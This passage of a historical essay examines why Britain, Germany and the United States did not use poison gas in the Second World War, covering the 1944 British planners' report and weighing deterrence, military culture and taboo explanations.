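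*Churchill and Gas* (Lewis, 2013) dates the planners' paper to 26 July, while Legro cites a Joint Planning Staff memorandum of 27 July. The dates probably mark two stages of the same paper, which the planners finished and the Chiefs of Staff took up within a day or so. Ismay sent Churchill a covering minute on 28 July, which met the deadline.

The planners thought that British and American gas stocks in Britain were enough for a "formidable" attack in the first and most important phase. By 1944, according to The Herald, the RAF had more than 700,000 gas bombs and spray tanks, and the army had almost 4.5 million shells and mines. The planners advised against assigning a fifth of Bomber Command to gas over a long period. If Britain used gas, they preferred a "massive hammer blow" by every British and American long-range bomber, mixing high explosive with phosgene and mustard. In the attack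 they had in mind, according to Schmidt, phosgene could cover 1,000 tactical targets or twenty cities, and mustard 1,500 tactical targets or sixty cities. The list of cities included Berlin, Hamburg, Cologne, Dresden and Leipzig.

They then argued against doing it. One objection was that gas would take bombers away from dropping high explosive and incendiaries, which the Chiefs of Staff, led by the RAF on this point, regarded as well tried and effective. The hammer blow would have made this loss very large, because it used the whole force.

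The planners also did not expect gas to be decisive. It would kill and injure great numbers of civilians and put pressure on the German leadership, but they doubted that the population had the initiative to revolt. Ismay told Churchill that the German authorities had kept control through months of heavy bombing and would have no more difficulty doing so under gas. This was the best-supported part of the case, because the Allies had been bombing German cities for years without causing a revolt. Ismay wrote that starting chemical and biological warfare would not have "a decisive effect on the result or the duration of the war", so it could hardly meet one of Churchill's two conditions, that it shorten the war by a year.

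On the ground, gas might help the Allies break through the German defences in France, but it would then slow their own advance, disrupt communications, unsettle civilian labour and damage relations with the French. German officers had disliked gas in 1939 and 1940 because it would have slowed their advance. The planners saw similar problems in southern France and the Mediterranean, where the Allies wanted help from civilians and partisans. In the Far East, stocks were too small to fight a gas war at the same time as one in Europe, and troops lacked adequate protection in tropical heat.

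The planners expected Germany to retaliate at once, mainly against London. They found the effects hard to judge, but thought that after five years of war people might resent a gas attack if they learned that the government could have avoided it. Ismay agreed with Churchill that the Allies could drop far more gas on Germany than Germany could drop on Britain, and that "other things being equal" this would favour using it. But other things were not equal, because the British public was in "no such inarticulate condition" as the German, meaning that British people could complain and their government would have to listen. Germany might also retaliate by forcing Allied prisoners to work in contaminated areas, and the Chiefs of Staff worried about the effect on morale at home.

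The planners also considered anthrax, but Britain could not have had enough for a sustained attack before the middle of 1945 (The Press, *Germ warfare plan in 1944*, 1974).

Schmidt doubts that the hammer blow was possible. American planners later calculated that an invasion of Japan would require far more gas than they had. Moon, in *Pressing at the Limits*, also finds that American preparations for gas warfare still lagged behind requirements in the summer of 1944. Schmidt suggests that British officers may have reassured Churchill by overstating what they could do, while arguing against doing it. This is possible, but it would have been a risky way to restrain him. Officers who wanted to stop the plan could have told him that they lacked the gas.

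### What the planners did not know

The planners were considering German retaliation with mustard gas and phosgene, because the Allies still did not know about tabun. Churchill's estimate of twenty tons to one also assumed that Germany would use these gases. A ton of tabun was far more dangerous than a ton of mustard gas, so tonnage was a poor guide to the harm each side could do. British doctors would also have had to treat casualties of a poison they had never seen.

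Germany might have had trouble delivering tabun to London, since its bombers would have had to get past much stronger British and American air forces. It could have put gas in its flying bombs and rockets, but von Hippel reports that German experts thought this would add little to the weapons' effect. Even so, knowing about tabun would have strengthened the case of the planners, who advised against gas while underestimating the weapon Germany might have used in reply.

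### Churchill gives way

Churchill replied on 29 July that he was "not at all convinced by this negative report" but could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time". He asked the Chiefs of Staff to keep the matter under review and bring it up again "when things get worse". His military advisers had objected on military grounds, and historians disagree about whether the clergy had any influence.

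A few days later his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, calculated that the RAF had enough mustard gas to contaminate about 900 square miles, more than the combined area of Berlin, Hamburg, Cologne, Essen, Frankfurt and Kassel. This did not answer the planners' objection, which was about the consequences of an attack rather than the supply of gas.

American troops had already begun to break through in Normandy in the last week of July, so the Allies no longer risked being penned in near the coast. In September V-2 rockets started hitting London, the kind of attack that Churchill had said might lead him to ask for gas. Yet the military historian Roger Parkinson, whose book was the subject of the report in The Press, found no further mention in the official documents of the July study or of starting a gas war. Churchill's interest in gas was serious, but it seems to have faded once the Allies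 were advancing, even with rockets falling on London.

That September, the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, a small Zionist group in Washington, asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to warn Germany that the United States would retaliate with gas unless Germany stopped murdering Jews with gas. Senior officers advising the Joint Chiefs replied that the killing would go on and that carrying out the threat would start an unrestricted gas war. They added that nobody should make such a threat without being ready to carry it out. The Joint Chiefs told the committee only that the matter did not "come within their cognizance", and Moon found no sign that it ever reached Roosevelt. He argues that the Allied leaders had promised retaliation to hold a military coalition together, and the Jews of occupied Europe had no government in it.

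### Pressure to use gas in Germany

By late August 1944 rumours were spreading in Germany that the country would use gas in a last effort to avoid defeat. Papers Past's *Poison Gas Boomerang for Germans*, a New Zealand press report of 31 August, repeated a story from Switzerland that factories in Bohemia and northern Italy were filling large orders for gas components. It added that the War Department in Washington was not worried, because the Allies were better prepared.

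The rumours had some basis, since a few of Hitler's associates wanted to use gas. In Famous Trials' *Cross-Examination of Albert Speer*, a transcript from the Nuremberg trial, Speer named Ley, Goebbels and Bormann, as Ambros had. He added Hermann Fegelein, an SS officer at Hitler's headquarters, and said he was unsure about Heinrich Himmler. Ley and Goebbels placed their hopes in tabun and sarin. Speer testified that nobody in military circles agreed with them. He said "all sensible Army people" thought gas warfare insane because the Allies controlled the air and German cities were completely unprotected.

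In August 1944 Speer summoned Ambros to discuss a new suggestion from the advocates of gas. Ambros described the meeting at his trial, in testimony reproduced by the history website PHDN. He said that he repeated the technical advice he had given Hitler in May 1943, that Speer agreed, and that "it was again possible to prevent the use of this terrible weapon." He did not explain how the meeting had prevented its use, given that he and Speer already agreed. Ambros never spoke to Hitler again and had no contact with the advocates, so he must have had little direct knowledge of how strong the pressure was.

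Speer claimed that he wrote to Hitler in October 1944 asking to stop production at the gas factories, arguing that air raids had made their raw materials, mainly cyanide, scarce and that other industries needed them. Hitler insisted that production continue whatever happened. Speer testified that he secretly cut off the supply of these materials in November, and that production slowed around the end of the year and then stopped.

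Parts of this account are believable. Speer said that the letter still existed and that Allied investigators had confirmed the fall in production. But the case made in the letter, as he described it, rested on shortages and not on any objection to gas. The shortages could have reduced output without his help, and the court had only his word for why he acted. He was on trial for his life and wanted to show that he had resisted Hitler. When the prosecutor, Robert Jackson, suggested that he had only feared Germany would get the worst of a gas war, Speer replied that he had also wanted to prevent crimes for which the Allies could hold the German people responsible after the war, a motive that helped his defence.

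Even if Speer told the truth, Germany could still have used gas. Cutting off cyanide in November 1944 could stop the factories from making more tabun, but Germany already had thousands of tons of it. Speer also admitted that he could not tell from his own observation whether anyone meant to start a gas war. He had heard from associates of Ley and Goebbels that they were discussing it.

Goebbels made another radical proposal after the Allies bombed Dresden in February 1945. According to Speer, he wanted Germany to renounce the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, which was separate from the Geneva Protocol on gas. When Jackson asked whether the proposal had included gas, Speer could only repeat what he had heard about discussions held the previous autumn.

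### Moving the stocks

German military orders from the last months of the war are better evidence than Speer's memory, and they show that the military was trying to avoid a gas war. On 4 February 1945 the high command ordered units to move gas stocks out of the enemy's path and not to destroy them. Legro explains that the high command wanted to prevent any release that might give the Allies a pretext for using gas. It gave gas stocks and factories top priority for transport despite a severe shortage of trains and trucks.

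Moving the stocks was dangerous. On 18 April an accident at a depot in central Germany contaminated the surrounding area for twenty kilometres. The military feared that the Allies would treat it as a German gas attack. It recommended halting the transfers and telling the Allies where the depots were, so that they could avoid the sites and recognise an accident. Hitler refused to disclose the locations.

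He may have refused in order to keep the option of using gas, but he may equally have been unwilling to give the enemy a list of German arsenals or reveal a secret that Germany had kept for years. Whatever his motive, he made a misunderstanding more likely, because Allied troops were overrunning central Germany and could have encountered leaking gas without warning. The Allies did not retaliate over the accident.

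Allied leaders still thought a last-minute German gas attack was possible. General George Marshall, the US Army chief of staff, later said that he had wanted to use gas on the Japanese island of Okinawa in the spring of 1945. He said this did not happen mainly because the British objected, fearing that Germany might use gas in Europe in its last weeks. Bernstein found no record that Marshall raised the idea with Roosevelt. On 23 April, five days after the depot accident, British intelligence judged Germany unwilling and unprepared to start using gas, but warned that Hitler might "recklessly order its use in the final stage of disintegration".

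### Did Hitler order gas attacks?

Hitler killed himself on 30 April, and Germany surrendered in the following days without having used gas. In a 1968 study of chemical warfare, Frederic Brown suggested that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end of the war and that officers and officials did not carry them out. Legro mentions this possibility only in a footnote.

The idea is conceivable. Hitler had insisted on continuing gas production and had refused to reveal the depots. Speer agreed at Nuremberg that Hitler did not care whether Germany survived him. If so, the threat of gas attacks on German cities might no longer have restrained him. Officials obstructed some of his late orders, and a spoken order could have gone unrecorded in the chaos of April 1945.

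But neither Legro nor Schmidt cites such an order, and the surviving orders suggest the opposite. An army preparing to use gas would have moved it to the front and issued it to the guns. The Germans were moving it to keep it away from the fighting, and in April their commanders were willing to tell the enemy where it was. Speer's testimony also counts against the idea. He told the court about Hitler's order to destroy bridges inside Germany and about his own efforts against gas, but he spoke only of rumours and of his fear that someone might use it. If Hitler had ordered a gas war and officials had blocked it, that would have been the best evidence Speer could have offered in his defence.

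## Competing explanations since 1945

One of the first explanations came from Ochsner, the commander of the German chemical troops, who wrote for the US Army in the late 1940s. He recalled that by the Normandy landings the Allies controlled the air so completely that a German gas attack "might have had incalculable consequences for our homeland". The political scientists Allison and Herzog quote him in *Gas, Norms, and Statistics* (2019) and count this as evidence for deterrence. But Ochsner gave this reason "quite apart from the moral and political aspects", so he did not think fear was the only one.

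By the 1970s most specialists accepted a mixture of causes. Price and Tannenwald (1996), in *Norms and Deterrence*, quote a typical list from SIPRI: each side had warned the other that it would retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas and the Geneva Protocol supported their position, and the armed forces were not ready to use it. Since then, scholars have mostly argued about which cause mattered most and whether one explains the others.

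### Fear of retaliation

In 2013 Julian Lewis, a British politician and historian of military planning, wrote to The Times disputing a columnist's claim that a "unique taboo" dissuaded Churchill from using gas in July 1944. Lewis wrote that restraint was "entirely due to mutual deterrence" and that the Geneva Protocol had "virtually no effect". He argued that the Nazis gassed Jews because their victims could not hit back, and did not gas armies that could. He added that the July 1944 staff report had rejected gas on purely military grounds.

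His point about the Nazis is hard to answer. A government that murdered people with gas had no moral objection to killing with it, so something else must explain why its leaders did not use it in battle. The staff report is weaker support for his argument. The planners expected German retaliation, but most of their objections, such as having to divert bombers from other work, would have applied even if Germany had no gas.

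Albert Speer's memoirs contain some of the best evidence that Hitler was thinking about retaliation. SIPRI quotes his account of a military conference in the autumn of 1944, where Hitler hinted that gas might stop the Soviet advance. Hitler speculated that Britain and the United States would accept gas warfare in the east because they now wanted the Soviet army stopped. Nobody at the conference agreed, and he did not raise it again. If Speer remembered this correctly, Hitler was looking for a way to use gas without Western retaliation, and Churchill's 1942 promise to the Soviet Union would have been the obstacle. Speer guessed that the generals kept silent because they feared the consequences.

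Moon's *Chemical weapons and deterrence* (1984) studied the war as a case of deterrence. His 1996 article, *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, finds that American conduct sometimes conflicted with declared policy, which depended heavily on the alliance. Historians usually describe that policy more simply, as automatic Allied retaliation if the Axis used gas. Roosevelt's failure to act on reports of Japanese gas attacks in China fits Moon's finding. German planners could have concluded that Roosevelt was bluffing, but they seem to have worried more about what Allied bombers could do than about how consistently he had kept his word.

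Deterrence explains Germany's behaviour in 1944 much better than its behaviour in the first two years of the war, when stockpiles were small. Even in those years, however, Germany may have feared forces that its enemies did not have.

### Hitler's own gassing

British gas temporarily blinded Hitler in Belgium in October 1918, and popular accounts often say that this is why he never used gas in battle. There is very little evidence for this explanation beyond those two facts. Speer's statement that Hitler had "always rejected gas warfare" is consistent with it, but in the same passage Speer described Hitler hinting at using gas against the Soviet army. Hitler was also disappointed in May 1943 to learn how little gas Germany had, and he later insisted that the factories keep working. The memory of 1918 may have made him more reluctant to use gas, but he was still willing to own it, to let his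 regime murder people with it, and to consider using it against soldiers.

### Usefulness and readiness

Another explanation is that gas was not worth the trouble. It could slow an army that wanted to advance, and it competed with explosives for aircraft. Even before Churchill's July 1944 minute, British officials had proposed gassing the launch sites of the flying bombs. The objection was that the Allies needed every available aircraft to support the invasion of France. According to SIPRI, Eisenhower was "decidedly against it".

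Germany also had trouble turning its chemical agents into usable weapons. In *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000), a short chapter, Legro says that many of Germany's newest agents were not available in deliverable form when the war began. Early victories with conventional weapons and growing shortages of raw materials then led Germany to give gas less attention, even apart from the fear of retaliation. SIPRI adds that German gas factories ran at only 10 to 12 per cent of capacity on average, and that a shortage of shell casings later limited the output of finished weapons.

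A gas war would have required very large quantities of munitions. For the planned 1945 invasion of the Japanese island of Kyushu, American planners wanted 32,000 tons of chemical munitions just to retaliate for sixty days. They estimated that using gas first would take four times as much.

The historian Edward Spiers called lack of preparedness "a principal reason" why the main belligerents did not use gas. Schmidt disagrees, arguing that unreadiness would not have stopped the Allies if the military situation had required gas, and that historians have underestimated how close they came to using it. But he also doubts that the Allies could have carried out the huge attack that their planners described in July 1944. These two claims are compatible, since Churchill might have ordered an attack that his forces could only partly carry out. The best evidence for Schmidt's view comes from June 1940,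 when Dill and Churchill wanted to use gas even though Britain had very little of it.

The usefulness of gas also varied with the situation. Price and Tannenwald point to Dunkirk, the Normandy beaches and the Pacific islands as places where gas could have helped one side a great deal. In Normandy, the Allied assault troops carried respirators and wore treated clothing, which would have reduced the effect of gas but not eliminated it. Armies never settled their arguments about how useful gas was.

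Readiness was partly a matter of choice. A government that expected to use gas could have made more shells, trained more men and given the factories more raw materials. SIPRI traces the early shortages partly to a "general disinclination" to acquire the means for gas warfare, which it says grew out of military attitudes before the war. This explanation leaves open why officers disliked gas so much.

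### Military culture

Legro argues that military culture prevented the use of gas, which did not fit the way officers believed they should fight. British officers disliked how civilian chemists had interfered in the First World War, and their army, built around traditional regiments, looked down on technical specialists. The RAF saw some use for gas but did not want to spend money on it that could go to explosive and incendiary bombs. The German army disliked gas mainly because it would have slowed an advance.

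To test this, Legro compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Governments had tried to restrict all three between the wars. The London Protocol of 1936 forbade submarines to sink merchant or passenger ships without first providing for the safety of the people aboard. No treaty covered bombing, but Britain and Germany agreed at the start of the war not to bomb undefended civilians. By October 1939 Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction, and the agreement on bombing broke down in 1940, but the limit on gas held.

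Legro asks why some accidents and violations led to escalation while others did not. He sets military culture against three older theories:

- Friction, an idea from the Prussian military writer Carl von Clausewitz, is the confusion and chance that upset plans in war. On this view, unwanted escalation is most likely when operations are complex, fighting is intense and information is poor.
- The security dilemma is the problem that one side's precautions frighten the other. Escalation is most likely when striking first brings a large advantage.
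- Traditional organisation theory expects armed services to want freedom of action and to use any weapon for which they have plans and trained units.

Unlike the third theory, the military culture theory allows for two services with similar weapons behaving differently. Legro offers the submarine cases as evidence. On 3 September 1939 the German submarine U-30 sank the British passenger liner Athenia, killing 112 people, although Hitler had ordered restraint. The submarine's captain said he had mistaken the liner for an armed merchant ship. But the evening was clear, and Legro blames a submarine service that trained its men to attack trade and not to miss a chance. In December the British submarine Salmon found the German liner Bremen, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the rules required. A German aircraft then drove the submarine away. British submariners had trained mainly to fight warships,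 and in their first accident of the war they sank one of their own submarines, the Oxley.

Bombing is the closest comparison with gas. British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach in May 1940, possibly without permission, and Germany did not retaliate. On 24 August twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the city, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin.

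In Legro's scoring of the cases, "yes" means an accident or escalation:

| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Traditional organisation theory | Military culture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain sinks the Oxley | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain and the Bremen | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| German submarines | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British bombing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
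| German bombing | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| British gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| German gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The military culture explanation fits all seven cases, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Legro chose the cases and decided what each theory predicted. The Oxley was a case of mistaken identity between British submarines and broke no rule about merchant ships. The two gas cases are also not independent, since Britain and Germany each had less reason to use gas while the other did not. More importantly, Legro leaves deterrence out of the table because he is studying escalation that governments did not want, so his comparison cannot show that culture mattered more than fear of retaliation.

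His account of the London raid also needs some care. The RAF had been pressing for a wider bombing campaign since the German invasion of France, but Churchill seized on the raid. In July he had asked about bombing Berlin, with 1 September as a planning date. The political scientist George Quester suggested that Churchill wanted to draw German bombers away from RAF airfields. Legro finds little direct evidence for this, and also notes that the fighter force was not yet in serious trouble on 24 August.

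Churchill was aggressive about both bombing and gas, but he received very different military advice on each. He wanted to bomb Berlin in 1940, and the RAF, which had spent twenty years preparing to bomb cities, carried out the raid. He also wanted to consider using gas first, in both 1940 and 1944, but his military advisers did not want a gas war, and in 1944 they talked him out of one.

Armies played down reports of gas from Jaslo onwards, which also fits Legro's theory. In 1942 fear for India gave British officers a reason to ignore Japanese gas attacks in China. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the British Chiefs of Staff still refused to accept the evidence. Legro takes this as a sign that culture, as well as the military situation, shaped their judgement. But the Chiefs took this position on 28 June, three weeks after the Normandy landings, when they had a new reason to avoid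 a gas war.

Individual officers could also disagree with their service about gas. Dill led the British army when he proposed using gas against a German landing. In 1942 Hugh Dowding, the former head of the RAF's fighter force, wrote in a draft article that Britain should use mustard gas in an air attack on Germany, but he had to delete the line because the Chiefs of Staff would not approve it. Their refusal suggests a strong institutional dislike of gas, though Dill's proposal suggests that the threat of defeat could overcome it.

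### A taboo

Price and Tannenwald think that even military culture does not fully explain why gas was not used, because it does not explain why officers and politicians treated gas as special. High explosives, incendiaries and submarines also killed in terrible ways, and fear of retaliation did not keep them out of the war. Deterrence can explain why a government avoids a weapon it dreads, but not why it dreads that weapon more than others that do as much harm.

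In their view, the special status of gas was partly an accident of history. The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed them, and delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. After the First World War, the chemical industry and supporters of gas warfare exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and protect military budgets. This frightened the public and strengthened the campaign for a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use, although a committee of experts had advised treating gas like other weapons. The resulting treaty never came into force, but its wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

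Price and Tannenwald call the taboo a necessary condition for the non-use of gas, but do not claim it was the only cause. They argue that without it armies would probably have adopted gas as an ordinary weapon. Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, adds that legal limits were at least partly responsible for the low priority Germany gave to gas, citing a history that two German specialists wrote for the US Army after the war. This is the most persuasive part of the taboo explanation for Europe, because it helps explain why stockpiles were so small when the war began.

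Their main evidence against deterrence is that countries have often declined to use gas on enemies who could not reply with it, as in Korea, Algeria and Vietnam. Their example from the Second World War, the American campaign against Japan, is weaker than they suggest. Japan had about 7,500 tons of gas, by one American estimate, and American and British officers worried that using gas in the Pacific would give Germany an excuse to use it in Europe. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed this second danger, and American resistance to gas then began to weaken. General Joseph Stilwell proposed considering it for the invasion of Kyushu, and the army's Chemical Warfare Service estimated that gas bombing could cause five to ten million Japanese casualties. The atomic bombs ended the war before anyone had to decide whether to use gas.

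In a minute of July 1944, Churchill dismissed the moral objection to gas, which is hard to reconcile with the taboo theory. Price and Tannenwald could reply that a taboo can restrain a leader who does not share it, if he expects others to object. Churchill's complaint about "the parsons" gives this reply some support. But the planners feared that the British public would blame the government for German retaliation, not that it would think gassing Germans was immoral.

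Roosevelt's pledge of June 1943 not to use gas first is better evidence. He could have threatened retaliation without promising anything, but he gave up a legal freedom that his officers might have wanted later. But the pledge also served deterrence, since an enemy has more reason to hold back if it expects the same restraint in return.

Legro's comparison raises a further problem because governments and the public had also condemned attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Condemnation alone therefore cannot explain why only the limit on gas survived. Deterrence explains the submarine case better, since the British surface fleet had already driven much of Germany's trade from the sea and British submarines had few merchant ships left to sink in reply. It explains the bombing case less well, because Britain and Germany could both hit each other's cities and went on to do so.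 Price and Tannenwald acknowledge that not examining cases where no taboo developed may be a weakness of their study.

The war also strengthened the taboo against gas, which makes it easy to exaggerate how strong the taboo was in 1939. Price describes a US Senate hearing in 1990 at which a speaker argued that gas must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used it, though nobody at the hearing knew why he had not.

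### Statistics, soldiers and polls

In 2019 Damir Kovačević, Afrimadona and Martin Claar used statistics to compare wars across the twentieth century and concluded that norms explained the decline of gas warfare between states better than deterrence did.

Allison and Herzog found serious problems in the study's data. The study reported 222 cases of chemical weapons use between 1900 and 2000, but these were 222 pairs of countries at war, most of which had not used such weapons, and the data stopped in 1990. Only 29 pairs met the study's own standard for a confirmed violation. Six of those were wrongly included, mostly because they involved other banned weapons, such as expanding bullets. One of the six was a supposed German gas attack on the Soviet Union in 1945, although the history cited for it explicitly stated that Germany had not used gas. Of the remaining 23 pairs, 18 came from the First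 World War and five from three other wars.

Allison and Herzog think changes in warfare may explain much of the decline. Gas works best against unprotected people who are crowded together and cannot move, and modern armies spread out and travel in vehicles. Iraq and Iran used gas in the 1980s in a war of trenches and mass attacks. Norms may still have mattered, but four wars are too few to separate their effect from the effects of usefulness and fear, and they cannot explain why Britain and Germany held back in a particular month of 1940 or 1944.

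*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) provides more direct evidence of wartime attitudes, using declassified answers from a 1944 survey of a representative sample of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. Of these soldiers, 24 per cent favoured using gas first against Japan, and another 67 per cent favoured using it only in retaliation. Support for gas was lower among soldiers who had been exposed to tear gas in training than among those who had not. This makes the story about Hitler's wound a little more plausible, but exposure to tear gas in a training exercise is very different from being blinded in battle.

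Most of these soldiers agreed with the official American policy of using gas only in reply. They may have thought first use was wrong, feared Japanese retaliation or simply accepted the President's promise. The result suggests that few American soldiers would have objected to retaliating. It is much weaker evidence about Europe, where the enemy was different, and no evidence of the views of the British and German commanders who advised their governments.

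American civilians also opposed using gas, but less so as the war went on. According to the National WWII Museum, 75 per cent disapproved in September 1944, 65 per cent in March 1945 and 54 per cent in June, after the heavy losses on Okinawa. A growing number were evidently willing to accept gas if the alternative was more American deaths.
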